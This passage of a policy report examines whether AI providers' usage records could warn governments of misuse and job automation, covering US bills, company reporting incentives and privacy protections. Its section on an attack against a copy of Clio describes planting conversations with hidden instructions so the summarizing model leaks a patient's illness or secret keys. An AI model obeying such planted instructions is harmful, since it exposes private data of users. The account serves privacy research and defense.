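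A government can use this lag to forecast when open-weight models will catch up, without any usage data. Mythos Preview, a closed Anthropic model from April 2026, was one of two models that month with some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. A lag of 6 to 7 months would give defenders until October or November to prepare for an open-weight equivalent. But AISI warned that past lags might not predict how quickly open-weight models would match jumps of this size.

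Usage data could even be misleading at this stage. If attackers leave Claude for a downloaded model, Anthropic's count of blocked requests and banned accounts falls while the danger grows. A regulator would need to check whether the drop coincided with new open-weight releases before treating it as good news.

### When the provider knows every user

Anthropic gives only selected organizations access to its Mythos models. Some get access through Project Glasswing, a program for finding and fixing security flaws. Anthropic has extended the program to about 150 more organizations in more than fifteen countries.

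With so few customers, unusual use is easier to notice. Suppose 200 organizations have access and each normally uses a billion tokens a month. A 50-million-token misuse project would add 5 percent to one customer's total. That increase could be ordinary variation, but the provider knows what work the customer is supposed to be doing and can ask about it. The provider would not notice the same project among millions of anonymous accounts.

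A provider that knows its customer may still not know who is using the account. In one of the cases on Anthropic's general-access models, an attacker used a company's stolen access key for about three weeks. Some customers also have agreements that the provider will keep none of their content, and the platform in the virus case used a service with such terms to hide its users' requests. A restricted program would probably have to disallow these agreements to make full use of its records.

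Anthropic lists no misuse of its restricted models. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the company selected the cases it published and few people had access. Anthropic still concluded that it can safely offer the most advanced biological abilities only to trusted users, because a classifier can't reliably infer a scientist's intentions. This requires deciding who counts as trusted. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* lists a project to add published criteria for "trusted partners" to Executive Order 14409, the current federal order on advanced AI.

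Restricted access also limits what the records can show, because they cover only the people least likely to misuse the model. Their main value as a warning is that they could reveal a leak, such as a stolen key or a customer reselling access, before the capability spreads further.

### A federal clearinghouse for dangerous capabilities

*An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, a Federation of American Scientists memo by Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, proposes a warning system based on tests of models. Developers of the largest models would have to report the results of tests for dangerous capabilities to an office in the US Commerce Department, and outside researchers could report voluntarily. If a company found that its new model could break into industrial control systems, for instance, the office would alert the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.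 The agency could verify the finding and arrange for infrastructure companies to use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) describes the process in more detail.

The memo separates this from incident reporting so that defenders can act before anyone has caused harm. A companion proposal, *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024), would set up a voluntary national hub for reports of AI failures, accidents and security breaches.

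Like other benchmarks, these tests can give a result before any customer uses the model. A government can also run them on an open-weight model without anyone's records, as AISI and CAISI both did with GLM-5.2. But the White House's voluntary reviews of hacking risk have so far left out open-weight models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

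But tests can't show whether anyone is trying to use an ability or whether a rival is copying it. Providers could report that information to the clearinghouse too. If one provider reported a campaign to copy hacking abilities, the clearinghouse could ask others to check for the same accounts and prompts. It would have to accept only serious findings, because the memo's budget of $8 million a year would cover 100 to 1,000 reports, and Anthropic alone had 832 banned accounts in one year that it could analyze in detail.

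### Which hazards usage data could warn of

| Hazard | Could providers' records give a useful warning? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale copying of a closed model | Yes | It takes many coordinated exchanges, before the copy comes out |
| Fraud that depends on thousands of conversations | Yes | The operation has to keep using the model |
| Cyberattacks that agents run through a provider | Sometimes | The records contain much of the attack, but it may be over in hours |
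| Development of biological weapons | Rarely | It may need few tokens, the research can look legitimate, and laboratory work leaves no record with the provider |
| Attacks with privately run open-weight models | No | No provider has any records |

The third premise therefore holds best for copying, which is also the hazard that could put other abilities beyond any provider's control. The useful records are those of individual accounts, which providers would need to compare with each other within days. A quarterly index of tokens by industry would add almost nothing, even for copying, because it would count the false accounts as ordinary customers.

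## Why companies would or would not report

The fourth premise is that companies will report promptly and truthfully even when the figures are unwelcome. AI companies readily report that rivals are copying their models. Anthropic gave US senators a count of Alibaba's exchanges because it was the injured party and had an interest in how the government responded. It would gain much less by reporting that its customers no longer needed claims handlers. Companies' reasons for reporting also differ along the chain from the model's developer to the final customer.

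### What each company stands to gain and lose

Consider again the law firm's contract-review tool, which involves a model developer, a cloud company, a software company and the firm itself.

Publishing strong usage figures can help a developer attract investors, and a company that publishes first can influence how everyone else measures AI. Economists outside Anthropic already use its categories of automation and augmentation. But detailed figures can reveal prices. If a developer reported that law firms had used 200 trillion tokens in a quarter and paid $100 million for them, a competitor could work out that the firms paid an average of 50 cents per million tokens, after private discounts, and offer them 45 cents. Publishing can also hurt a company's reputation, as the alarming news stories about Anthropic's automation figures suggest. A developer that expects such coverage, or new regulation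 after it, has a reason to publish less newsworthy figures.

Cloud companies may have the broadest records, because each can run several developers' models and bill thousands of businesses. Those businesses trust them with confidential work, so cloud companies have little to gain from telling a government what their customers do. Coyle writes in *Measuring AI* that there is no official index of cloud computing prices because the companies do not provide the data. Researchers build unofficial indexes from prices listed on websites, which would miss privately negotiated discounts. Statistical agencies have tried to get better access to technology companies' data, with limited success, according to Coyle. A price index would reveal less about customers than a breakdown of AI use by sector, so cloud companies may be even less willing to provide the breakdown.

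The software company has a profit margin to protect. A law firm that pays $200 per lawyer per month for its tool might ask for a lower price if it learned that the tool uses only $15 of tokens. The law firm's own clients might likewise object to paying for ten hours of contract review if they learned that a model had done most of it. Larger employers also have to consider their staff, unions and regulators. In return for reporting, the software company's customers would get a benchmark against other firms in their industry, which is useful but not urgent.

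All four may have reasons to bend their figures, and the direction depends on who will read them.

| Company | Reason to make AI use look larger | Reason to make it look smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | To impress investors and new customers | To avoid blame for job losses, or rules that apply above a certain size |
| Cloud company | To show demand for its data centers | To avoid attention to sensitive customers |
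| Software company | To sell an ordinary product as an AI product | To hide how little it spends on AI per customer |
| Business customer | To look modern, or to blame AI for layoffs made for other reasons | To avoid disputes with staff, clients or regulators |

Constant exaggeration would do little harm to a warning system. If a developer always overstated its traffic from legal work by 20 percent, the growth rate would still be right. The danger is a change in the incentive to misreport, for example when a company prepares to sell shares or when layoffs in one of its main markets become a political issue. The reported figures could then rise or fall with no change in use.

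### Why each would rather others went first

A company that reports bears the costs itself but shares the benefits with others. Suppose each of four providers that reports gives every provider, including itself, $2 million of benefit, perhaps because better data leads to better-designed rules, and loses $5 million by revealing information to competitors. A provider that reports alone loses $3 million overall. If all four report, each gains $8 million, loses $5 million and ends up $3 million ahead. But any one of them could then stop reporting and keep $6 million of benefit at no cost. All four could therefore sensibly support a law that binds everyone while refusing to publish the same figures voluntarily. OpenAI's call for a rule on tracking recursive self-improvement fits this pattern, though OpenAI may have other reasons for it.

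Each company can also truthfully say that another company has better records. The developer does not know who the cloud company's customers are, the cloud company may not read their prompts, and the software company sees only how its own product is used.

Competition law gives companies another reason for caution, because competitors that exchange recent, detailed business data may find it easier to coordinate prices. Until 2023, US antitrust agencies had guidance, written for health care but widely followed elsewhere, on exchanges they would not normally challenge. The data had to be more than three months old, each statistic had to combine data from at least five companies, and none could supply more than a quarter of it. AI companies would have difficulty meeting the last two conditions. SeedAI estimates that four providers had 86 percent of enterprise use, and use within a single industry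 could easily be more concentrated. The guidance's withdrawal leaves companies less certain about what is allowed. This concern applies mainly to arrangements among the companies themselves. A law requiring them to report to a statistical agency would largely remove it, provided the agency did not publish figures from which they could work out each other's sales.

### What companies publish by choice

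The usage studies from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google show that companies will publish a lot without any law, including some unflattering results.

Each company decides what to count. Google publishes token counts, Anthropic publishes revenue, and Microsoft and OpenAI mainly publish growth rates. These figures may all be accurate, but nobody could combine them to find out how fast AI use is growing in a particular industry, such as insurance.

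Companies also choose which dates their reports cover. Most editions of Anthropic's index covered only about a week. A company that looked at its data before picking the week could avoid an awkward result. There is no sign that Anthropic did this, and its recent move to daily samples makes it harder.

The larger risk is that companies stop publishing. In *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, a paper for the Economic Innovation Group think tank, Goldschlag warns that a firm may decide at any point that producing public statistics is no longer profitable. A firm would be most tempted to stop when the results became embarrassing, which is also when a labor ministry would most need them. Even a company that cooperates may withhold the most sensitive part, as Anthropic did with its redactions in METR's assessment.

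### How OpenAI's revenue was both $70 billion and $50 billion

Revenue figures get far more scrutiny than usage figures, but even they can vary a lot with the method. On September 29, 2026, Mills (2026, *Scoop*) reported for Axios that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was approaching $70 billion. Nine days later, Mills (2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*) put it at $50 billion. Most of the difference arose because the two figures treated sales through partners differently.

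Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 for an AI service, and the cloud company keeps $20. Under Anthropic's method, the developer records $100 of revenue and lists the $20 as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales, which here would be $80. Either way, the developer has $80 left before its other costs. Mills reports that both methods comply with US accounting rules, and that the choice depends partly on which company controls the relationship with the customer. The $70 billion figure was an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue by Anthropic's method, because investors wanted to compare the two companies.

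That is a legitimate reason to produce a second figure. But the second figure was also more flattering, and not everyone understood how it differed when investors saw it. KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, a Reuters story, cites a source who said the figure OpenAI gave investors for September was lower than it had signaled earlier. Wheatley (2026), in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*, describes the fall in AI companies' share prices that followed. Finance directors who remember that episode may be less willing to publish a new number they might later have to revise.

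A government database that recorded $70 billion one month and $50 billion the next would show a 29 percent fall in AI spending even if use had not changed. Token counts could be inconsistent in the same way, since perhaps a third of the inference on OpenAI's models runs outside its own data centers and no accounting standard specifies whether OpenAI should count those tokens. Investors had money at stake and the revenue discrepancy came out within days, but an error in the token count for legal services might go unnoticed for years.

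### The Workforce Transparency Act

The *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (S. 4476), a bill before Congress, comes closest of any US proposal to collecting providers' usage records. Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Ted Budd, a Republican, introduced it on April 30. It would set up a voluntary system for companies to send summaries of AI use to the Department of Labor.

Providers and "enterprise customers" could submit data under the bill. A provider is any organization that develops, deploys or makes available an AI system for consumers or businesses, which is broad enough to include cloud and software companies. An enterprise customer is a business, government body or other institution with a negotiated contract that governs data use, confidentiality or disclosure, so a small firm that signed up online under standard terms could not submit its own data as a customer. The bill excludes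 systems designed mainly for their maker's internal use, so the data would reveal little about how AI companies automate their research.

The bill lists four kinds of data, which participants would supply as far as reasonably feasible:

- how interactions divide among broad tasks, such as writing, coding, research and translation
- the same breakdown by state or metropolitan area
- the same breakdown by adult age range
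- changes in use over time, by task.

This list does not mention tokens, spending, industry codes or the split between automation and augmentation, though it is not exhaustive and a company could volunteer more. Percentages by task are a poor measure of growth because they would stay the same if a provider's use rose tenfold in every category. Companies could fill this gap by reporting volumes under the fourth item, but they could also comply with the bill by reporting only changes in the percentages.

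Timing is another weakness. The department could accept only data that was at least 91 days old. The bill gives no reason for this, although it matches the three-month rule in the old antitrust guidance. In the earlier example, a rise in token use that began in January gave an analyst five months' warning of job cuts in September. Under the bill, providers could not submit complete figures for February until May 30. If the department took a month to publish them, the analyst would not have a second reading until the end of June, which would leave only about two months' warning. Sen. Mark Warner's office expects companies to keep submitting "on a regular cadence" (*Workforce Transparency Act of 2026 Section-by-section*, 2026), but the bill sets no schedule and does not require them to continue. A company could submit two years of past data once and never take part again.

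#### What the bill protects

Companies could not submit trade secrets, performance data about a specific employer or customer, or information that can be linked to a person. They would have to combine and anonymize the rest. Submissions would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. The department would run a public database and report to Congress every year, but could not attribute any figure to a particular company.

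The most important exclusion covers information that a company's agreements with customers forbid it to disclose, or that its own policies promise to protect. This is reasonable, since a voluntary scheme should not break existing promises. But a large bank could keep its AI use out of the data through its contract, and a provider could keep out all its customers' use by rewriting its privacy policy. The businesses with negotiated contracts are probably those that have built AI most deeply into their operations, so the scheme could lose much of the use that matters most for automation.

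The rule against attribution would make the data harder to interpret. If three providers took part and one with 40 percent of the recorded use dropped out, the total would fall by 40 percent, and the department could not tell readers which company had left. It could deal with this by publishing growth rates only for companies that reported in both periods, but with so few participants, even that might reveal who they were.

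#### What companies would get in return

The bill offers companies no payment, tax relief or legal immunity for reporting. Federal agencies could not draw an adverse inference against a company that stayed out, so it would lose nothing by doing so. If a provider stopped reporting in the quarter when automation jumped, the department could note the gap but could not hold it against the provider. The department could seek a court order against a company for knowing and willful misrepresentation, but the bill sets no fine. Choosing a flattering measure would not normally count as misrepresentation.

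Even so, *Warner, Budd Introduce Legislation to Collect Data on AI's Impact, Guide Lawmakers* (2026), a release from Sen. Mark Warner's office, lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the bill's supporters, along with the Business Software Alliance, SeedAI and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson. Meta is the only one of the four providers in SeedAI's estimate that is not listed. The companies would be free to ignore the scheme, so their endorsements are weak evidence that they would submit useful data. They may also hope that a national standard will discourage compulsory rules. The bill's findings mention reducing "fragmentation across States."

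The supporters seem to expect the data to show different things. Microsoft and the Business Software Alliance mention productivity gains and new jobs, while the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, mentions more than 100,000 layoffs and wants Congress to go further. If reporting is voluntary, companies that expect good news are more likely to take part.

### Bills that ask employers instead

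Several other bills would collect information from the businesses that use AI. Warner had already introduced a much stricter one, the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025) (S. 3108), with Senator Josh Hawley in November 2025. It would require major companies and federal agencies to report to the Department of Labor every quarter, according to Sen. Mark Warner's office (2025). They would have to count employees laid off because AI had replaced or automated their work, employees hired or retrained because of AI, and vacancies left unfilled for reasons substantially related to it, according to Foley & Lardner's *Navigating Workplace AI When Federal, State Policies Clash* (2026).

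The count of unfilled vacancies is the most promising part, because hiring tends to fall before employment does and providers' records don't cover hiring. But companies could easily understate the count, because a decision not to advertise a job may leave neither the record nor the angry former employee that a layoff does. Employers would also have to judge the cause themselves. A company worried about criticism could cite weak demand, and one that wanted to impress investors could cite AI.

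The *Artificial Intelligence Data Authorization and Transparency Act* (S. 4742, 2026), or AI DATA Act, would rely on surveys. It would require the Census Bureau to include AI questions in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey for ten years and publish the results quarterly. It would also have the Department of Labor publish monthly figures on job openings, hiring and departures by industry, occupation and area. Survey answers are less likely to bring a company bad publicity than a report of its own layoffs, so companies have less reason to distort them. But these surveys would not measure how many tokens a firm uses, and most businesses now don't respond to the Census questionnaire.

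*H.R. 9381* (2026), the AWARE Act, is the least specific. It would require the Bureau of Labor Statistics to report on AI use in workplaces. PolicySoup's *AWARE Act* notes that collection would have to begin within 18 months of enactment, so if the bill became law in January 2027, the first data might not be collected until July 2028. The bill's sponsor, Tim Walberg, chairs the House committee considering it, which may help its chances. He argues in a release from his office, *Chairman Walberg Leads Bill to Modernize Workforce Data for Age of AI* (2026), that reliable information is needed to guide training and education.

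| Bill | Who would supply the data | Compulsory for companies? | Latest recorded step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workforce Transparency Act (S. 4476) | AI providers and their larger customers | No | Senate labor committee, April 30, 2026 |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act (S. 3108) | Major companies and federal agencies | Yes | Senate labor committee, November 5, 2025 |
| AI DATA Act (S. 4742) | Employers and households, through surveys | The bill adds no duty to respond | Senate labor committee, June 10, 2026 |
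| AWARE Act (H.R. 9381) | The Bureau of Labor Statistics would decide | Not specified | House education and workforce committee, June 22, 2026 |

None of the four bills appears to have left committee by December 2026. Sponsors would have to reintroduce any that have not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. S. 3108 has a House version, the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2026) (H.R. 9352), introduced in June.

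Other lawmakers have tried to combine voluntary and compulsory reporting. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026) describes the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, which would encourage companies to share data on their AI adoption but require them to disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff. The bill's sponsors were still seeking support at a Senate hearing in July. Gold's *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (2026) reports that in September four senators from both parties announced a bill that would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies.

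New York may act before Congress does. Its AI Labor Information Act would require private employers to report how AI is affecting their workforce and business practices. In late August, supporters were urging Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it (New York State Senate, *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act*, 2026).

### Giving the records to statisticians

Goldschlag instead recommends that AI companies sign data-sharing agreements with the statistical agencies. A provider would give the agency its list of business customers, and the agency would match them to its own confidential records of employers, as it already matches companies to patents. The matching would also supply industry codes, which Goldschlag doubts AI companies have the information to assign themselves. The agency could then compare hiring at heavy and light users of AI in the same industry,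 which neither side could do alone. He also wants a standard method for sorting AI use by task, so that companies could not each pick their own.

This arrangement would expose a company less than publishing its figures would, because competitors would not see them and statistical agencies work under strict limits on how they use the data. The company would still have to consent, however, and the cloud price index shows that companies can withhold consent for years.

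The government could also ask buyers what they spend. In October 2025, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Comments on Revision to the Annual Integrated Economic Survey* proposed that the Census Bureau ask businesses for their spending on AI, including API credits and inference fees. Goldschlag expects the survey's 2025 edition to include a question on AI expenses, but as of mid-2026 the bureau had published results only for 2023. Data that late can't provide a warning, but it could help catch misreporting. If providers reported $3 billion in sales to insurers and insurers reported spending $2 billion, statisticians would know to look for a reseller, a wrong industry code or a false figure. Tax authorities similarly compare sellers' and buyers' records of the same sale.

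### China's national token count

China regularly announces a national total for token use, which the American proposals lack. Liu Liehong, the head of the National Data Administration, told a forum in Beijing that the country was using 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026. He also gave the token an official Chinese name, *ciyuan*, and called it the settlement unit between the supply of technology and commercial demand. Tech Wire Asia says his agency now announces the figure much as other governments report industrial output.

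TechRadar's *Today, the token economy is emerging* gives an intermediate figure of 100 trillion tokens a day at the end of 2025, up from 100 billion at the start of 2024. A thousandfold rise in two years means use doubled about every two and a half months. The increase to 140 trillion by March implies a doubling time of around six months, so growth seems to have slowed a lot, which the first and last figures alone would not show.

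It is hard to tell how much of the slowdown is real, because the method is unclear. TechRadar credits the data to a different agency, the National Bureau of Statistics. Neither outlet explains which companies the count covers, or whether it includes text that agents reread, models that firms run on their own machines, or use of Chinese models by customers abroad. A change in coverage could affect the total as much as a change in use. If the agency had added companies that together processed 30 trillion tokens a day between December and March, use at the companies it already counted would have grown by 10 percent rather than 40.

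Incentives in China also differ from those in the United States. An American provider might worry that a high figure for one industry would look like a threat to jobs. Chinese officials present the national total as a sign of progress, and the companies that supply the data have little reason to contradict them. Both can gain from counting as much as possible. A government that can compel every company to report may therefore still get a total that is too high. China's published total also has no breakdown by sector or task that outsiders could check against hiring.

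## Privacy and business secrets

China's token count combines everyone's use, so it reveals almost nothing about any one person or company. A breakdown detailed enough to warn of automation in insurance would reveal more. The fifth premise is that reporting can protect people and firms without losing the detail needed for early warning.

Users, their employers and AI providers want to keep different information private. Someone who asks a chatbot about a diagnosis doesn't want an employer to find out. A drug company doesn't want rivals to notice that its AI use for clinical trial documents has tripled, because they might infer that it is about to seek approval for a drug. Providers want to keep their prices and market shares secret. If only two providers served law firms and an agency published their combined total of 300 billion tokens, the provider that sold 200 billion would know that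 the other sold 100 billion.

Measuring inference compute by industry poses little privacy risk to users because it relies on billing totals, so nobody has to read prompts. Measuring it by task requires a person or a model to read conversations, many of which are sensitive. In one sample, about 10 percent of conversations with Claude contained details that could identify a person, a small group or a specific organization.

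### How Clio protects conversations

That figure comes from Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, which describes the system Anthropic uses to study conversations. Anthropic now calls it Anthropic Insights. A model does the reading, and analysts see only descriptions of groups:

1. Claude reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wants done. Its instructions are to leave out names, places and other identifying details.
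2. Software groups similar answers and drops any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
3. Claude writes a title and a short description for each remaining group, again without private details.
4. Claude checks the descriptions, and the system removes any that could identify someone.

In a test on 5,000 conversations, the share containing private information fell from about 10 percent to 1.5 percent after the first step, and to zero in the final descriptions. But a model did the scoring, so the test could have missed the same private information as the fourth step.

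A team at Imperial College London has also tested the system, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026). The team had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to identify users from the group descriptions in three outside studies, each of about 250,000 conversations. It identified nobody, but it linked one group to a popular open-source project whose distinctive wording remained in the description. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially.

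These protections also make mistakes harder to find. Anthropic found that some of the outside researchers' questions produced misleading categories, and nobody could check those categories against the conversations. The process was also slow, as the conversations dated from April and May and the results came out in August.

### An attack on a copy of Clio

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (*CLIOPATRA*, 2026) built their own copy of Clio and tried to learn people's illnesses from its published descriptions of groups of conversations. Suppose the system drops groups of fewer than 50 conversations. An attacker who knows a patient's age, sex and one symptom plants 49 conversations about a similar patient, containing hidden instructions for the model to name the disease. If the real patient's conversation joins them, the group reaches 50 and the description can reveal the disease. Otherwise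 the system drops the group, so the attacker rarely gets a wrong answer.

They tested this on 100 invented patients, mixed with 1,000 real conversations from a public collection. When the copy ran on Claude models, the attacker got a confident answer for 17 patients, all correct. With Alibaba's Qwen models, the attacker got one for 65 patients, nearly all correct. In a further test, Clio's final check flagged none of the 163 descriptions from which the attacker had extracted a disease. The method also threatens firms. A similar attack recovered secret access keys from 56 of 100 invented programming requests, although those requests told the model to reproduce the key exactly.

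The attack works less well on large samples. With 100,000 conversations and five known symptoms, it succeeded for 2 percent of patients on the Claude models. Anthropic considers planting conversations impractical, because it publishes a study's sampling dates only afterwards and random sampling would leave out most of the planted conversations. If a study sampled 250,000 of 500 million conversations, an attacker would have to plant about 98,000 to get 49 into the sample. Annamalai and colleagues reply that someone close to a study could know its design in advance, and that malicious users already send millions of conversations.

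Anthropic counted 151 million exchanges from Alibaba's accounts, so such volumes are possible. But the patient's own conversation would have only a 1 in 2,000 chance of being sampled, however many conversations the attacker planted. The attack therefore seems a poor way to expose a particular person through an occasional study. The risk would be greater in a warning system that took large samples every month, which it would need to measure rare tasks.

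A simpler design would avoid much of this risk. OpenAI's study of ChatGPT used fixed labels, which leave an attacker no free-text description to manipulate, and published only results that combined at least 100 users. Labels such as "insurance claims" could be enough for a labor ministry, but a use nobody had thought to list would end up under "other."

### A new use with three customers

Statistical agencies have long hidden small groups in their tables. Suppose an agency hides every cell (one table entry, such as insurers' token use for claims) with fewer than ten customers. Three insurers start letting AI agents settle claims without human review, and the number doing so doubles each quarter.

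| Quarter | Insurers | Tokens a month | What the agency publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 3 | 6 billion | Nothing |
| April–June | 6 | 15 billion | Nothing |
| July–September | 12 | 40 billion | A first figure |
| October–December | 24 | 90 billion | A second figure, and so a growth rate |

If the first insurers cut jobs in September, the public would see the new use only after the cuts had begun. The rule does prevent some false alarms, because most uses with three customers are probably trials that never spread. But it hides a use shared by the country's three largest insurers just as it hides one shared by three small brokers.

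The agency may also have to hide larger cells, because readers can sometimes work out a missing figure by subtraction. Anthropic gives the example of 100 conversations in which users' frustration is "low" in 70 percent and "medium" in 29 percent, so the one remaining conversation must be "high." Anthropic does not count this as a privacy harm unless it exposes someone, but a statistical agency would normally hide a second cell so that readers could not calculate the first.

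In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) planted secrets such as fake email addresses in 3,000 invented conversations. Summaries that quoted users leaked secrets in 50 of the 52 groups of conversations that contained any. Hiding groups of fewer than 25 and deleting text that looked like contact details or the planted secrets stopped every leak, but also cut the number of published groups from 54 to 32. Real secrets are harder to delete because they don't follow known patterns.

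### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much anyone can learn about one participant from a published result. The publisher usually meets it by adding random noise, and a number called epsilon sets how strict the limit is. If epsilon is 1, no result can be more than about 2.7 (*e*^1) times as likely with a customer's data as without it. If a rival thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a certain bank's use is in the data, the published figure could reasonably raise that estimate to 23 percent at most. A smaller epsilon protects the bank more but requires more noise. An epsilon of 10 guarantees very little protection, because the factor rises to about 22,000.

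The amount of noise also depends on how much one customer can change the total. Suppose an agency publishes token totals and any customer can add up to a billion tokens. A standard method draws noise from the Laplace distribution, a bell-like curve with a sharp peak, whose standard deviation is

√2 × (largest contribution) / epsilon = 1.41 × 1 billion / 1 ≈ 1.4 billion tokens.

This is an error of 0.7 percent in a cell of 200 billion tokens, but in a cell of 500 million the typical error is nearly three times the true figure. The published number for the smaller cell would be below zero about 30 percent of the time. If use in that cell doubled to a billion tokens, nobody could tell from the published figures.

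Frequent publication makes the problem worse, because the epsilons add up. If the agency publishes monthly with an epsilon of 1 per release, a customer who appears in all twelve releases has a total epsilon of 12 for the year. To keep the yearly total at 1, the agency would need twelve times as much noise each month, with a standard deviation of about 17 billion tokens. Even the 200-billion cell would then have an error of 8.5 percent, more than enough to hide a month's growth in many sectors.

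*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) also applies the method to conversation summaries. It describes a Google system similar to Clio that adds noise when it groups conversations, measures the groups and chooses keywords. A model then writes each description from the keywords alone. The system captured 91 percent of topics without noise, 72 percent at a total epsilon of 17, and 8 percent at a total epsilon of 5. Lowering epsilon from 17 to 5 also cut the number of groups from about 3,700 to 300.

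Much of the loss came with the first reduction in epsilon, which removed only 11 percent of the summaries but 36 percent of the topic coverage. Some kinds of conversation therefore probably disappeared entirely, but the researchers could not tell which. More recent work, such as *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026), uses Urania's approach as a baseline.

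Noise weakened the attack on Clio when Annamalai and colleagues tried it on a version of Urania. With an epsilon of 25, at most about half of the attacker's confident answers were correct, but with an epsilon of 50, they were all correct for one family of models. Kairouz also helped create Urania, but the result is what one would expect from the mathematics. A more serious limitation for businesses is that Urania protects single conversations, so a bank whose staff have a million conversations gets far less protection as a whole.

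### Keeping the signal

Minimum group sizes and noise both remove small, new and concentrated uses first, and these are often the uses that would provide an early warning. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is a poor tool for finding things that seldom happen, even when one instance, such as an extreme case of misuse, could matter a great deal. Anthropic evidently considers the protected version too coarse for finding misuse. For that purpose, it switches off the minimum group sizes and the final check, and a few authorized staff can trace the results to accounts.

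An agency could get around the problem by using coarser categories. The three insurers would not show up in a cell for claims settled without review, but the agency could include them in a cell for all insurance claims. If that cell held 600 billion tokens a month, their 6 billion would add 1 percent, so the agency would see the change only once it was large.

An agency could also cap each customer's contribution to reduce the noise it needs to add. With a cap of 10 million tokens and an epsilon of 1, the standard deviation of the noise falls to 14 million. A 500-million-token cell from 50 customers using 10 million each would then be easy to see. If three customers accounted for the same 500 million, the capped total would be only 30 million, and the noise would be about half of that. According to slides from a 2026 USENIX conference, Google already uses capped, noisy counts, with an epsilon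 of 1 per user for discovering categories.

Caps change what the figures measure. The claims office that went from 200 million to 2 billion tokens a month would count as 10 million both times. That would have prevented a false alarm, because the office was handling the same number of claims. But a cap would also hide a real increase in use by existing customers, which adoption surveys miss too.

The best solution is probably to let a few officials see the small cells in confidence and publish only the large ones. Statistical agencies already work this way. The CIO Council's *Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (2002)* summarizes the main US law, often known as CIPSEA. The law covers information that people or organizations give an agency for statistical purposes under a pledge of confidentiality, so it can protect a company's plans as well as a person's secrets.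 An official who willfully discloses such information faces up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $250,000, or both, according to the text on govinfo. The National Academies' *Practice 8* explains that agencies can also give outside researchers access to specified records as their "agents."

A provider could give the Census Bureau its customers' token totals by task, under the kind of data-sharing agreement that Goldschlag recommends. Statisticians could then match the customers to employer records in a secure system. They might find that the three insurers employed 40 percent of the country's claims handlers, which would be a far more useful warning than a count of three customers. Brookings proposes that providers aggregate and anonymize the data before sharing it, which is safer but would prevent this matching.

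Officials who see the warning through confidential access can't pass all of it on. CIPSEA generally prohibits the agency from giving identifiable records to outsiders without the company's consent. The statisticians could tell the labor ministry that firms with many claims handlers had begun settling claims without review, but only if nobody could work out which firms. In an industry with a few very large companies, even that statement might identify one of them.

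### When the provider keeps no conversations

Many businesses don't let their provider keep their conversations. Under a zero data retention agreement, OpenAI promises not to keep prompts or responses after processing a request (*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, 2026). The provider still counts tokens for billing, so it can break usage down by industry, but it can't later sort the conversations by task. Tamkin and colleagues excluded customers with these agreements from their 2024 study.

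In 2026 Anthropic tried to limit zero retention for its strongest models. Starting with Claude Fable 5, it kept business customers' data for 30 days, because serious misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts, and checking one exchange at a time would miss it. Banks, hospitals and other regulated companies objected. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, from September, describes the replacement, designed with more than 100 customers. Records can stay in the customer's own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Automated systems search the records for misuse and send any warnings to the customer, and no Anthropic employee needs to read them. In the meantime, Anthropic's current terms allow commercial customers to use the Fable models with zero retention.

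This protects customers' secrets well, but the provider may learn less about misuse and so have less to report to a government. It also leaves gaps in the task data for finance and health care, where rapid automation could affect many office workers.

A provider could instead label each request by task while processing it, update that task's count, and then delete the content. OpenAI is testing a similar system for safety, called Private Safety Processing, which looks for misuse across related requests and would send the company only a narrow safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). A count of tasks would reveal less than a safety warning about a particular customer. However, customers would have to agree to the counting in their contracts, and many chose zero retention because they didn't want anyone to analyze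 their work.

### Could it become surveillance?

A system that counts conversations about insurance claims could also be used to surveil users. In Anthropic Insights, a researcher writes a question in ordinary language and Claude answers it for every conversation in the sample. Someone could replace "What task is the user working on?" with "Is the user organizing a strike?" or "Is the user in the country illegally?" This would be fairly cheap, since Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49 in 2024. They list interference with civil liberties as a possible misuse of such tools.

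People may change their behavior even if nobody misuses the system. Mehta warns that published summaries could deter people from asking about mental health, domestic violence, immigration or wrongdoing at work. Firms have similar worries about governments. A company that expects tax inspectors or competition authorities to take an interest in its records might move its most sensitive work to a model on its own machines. That would make the data less complete and less trusted.

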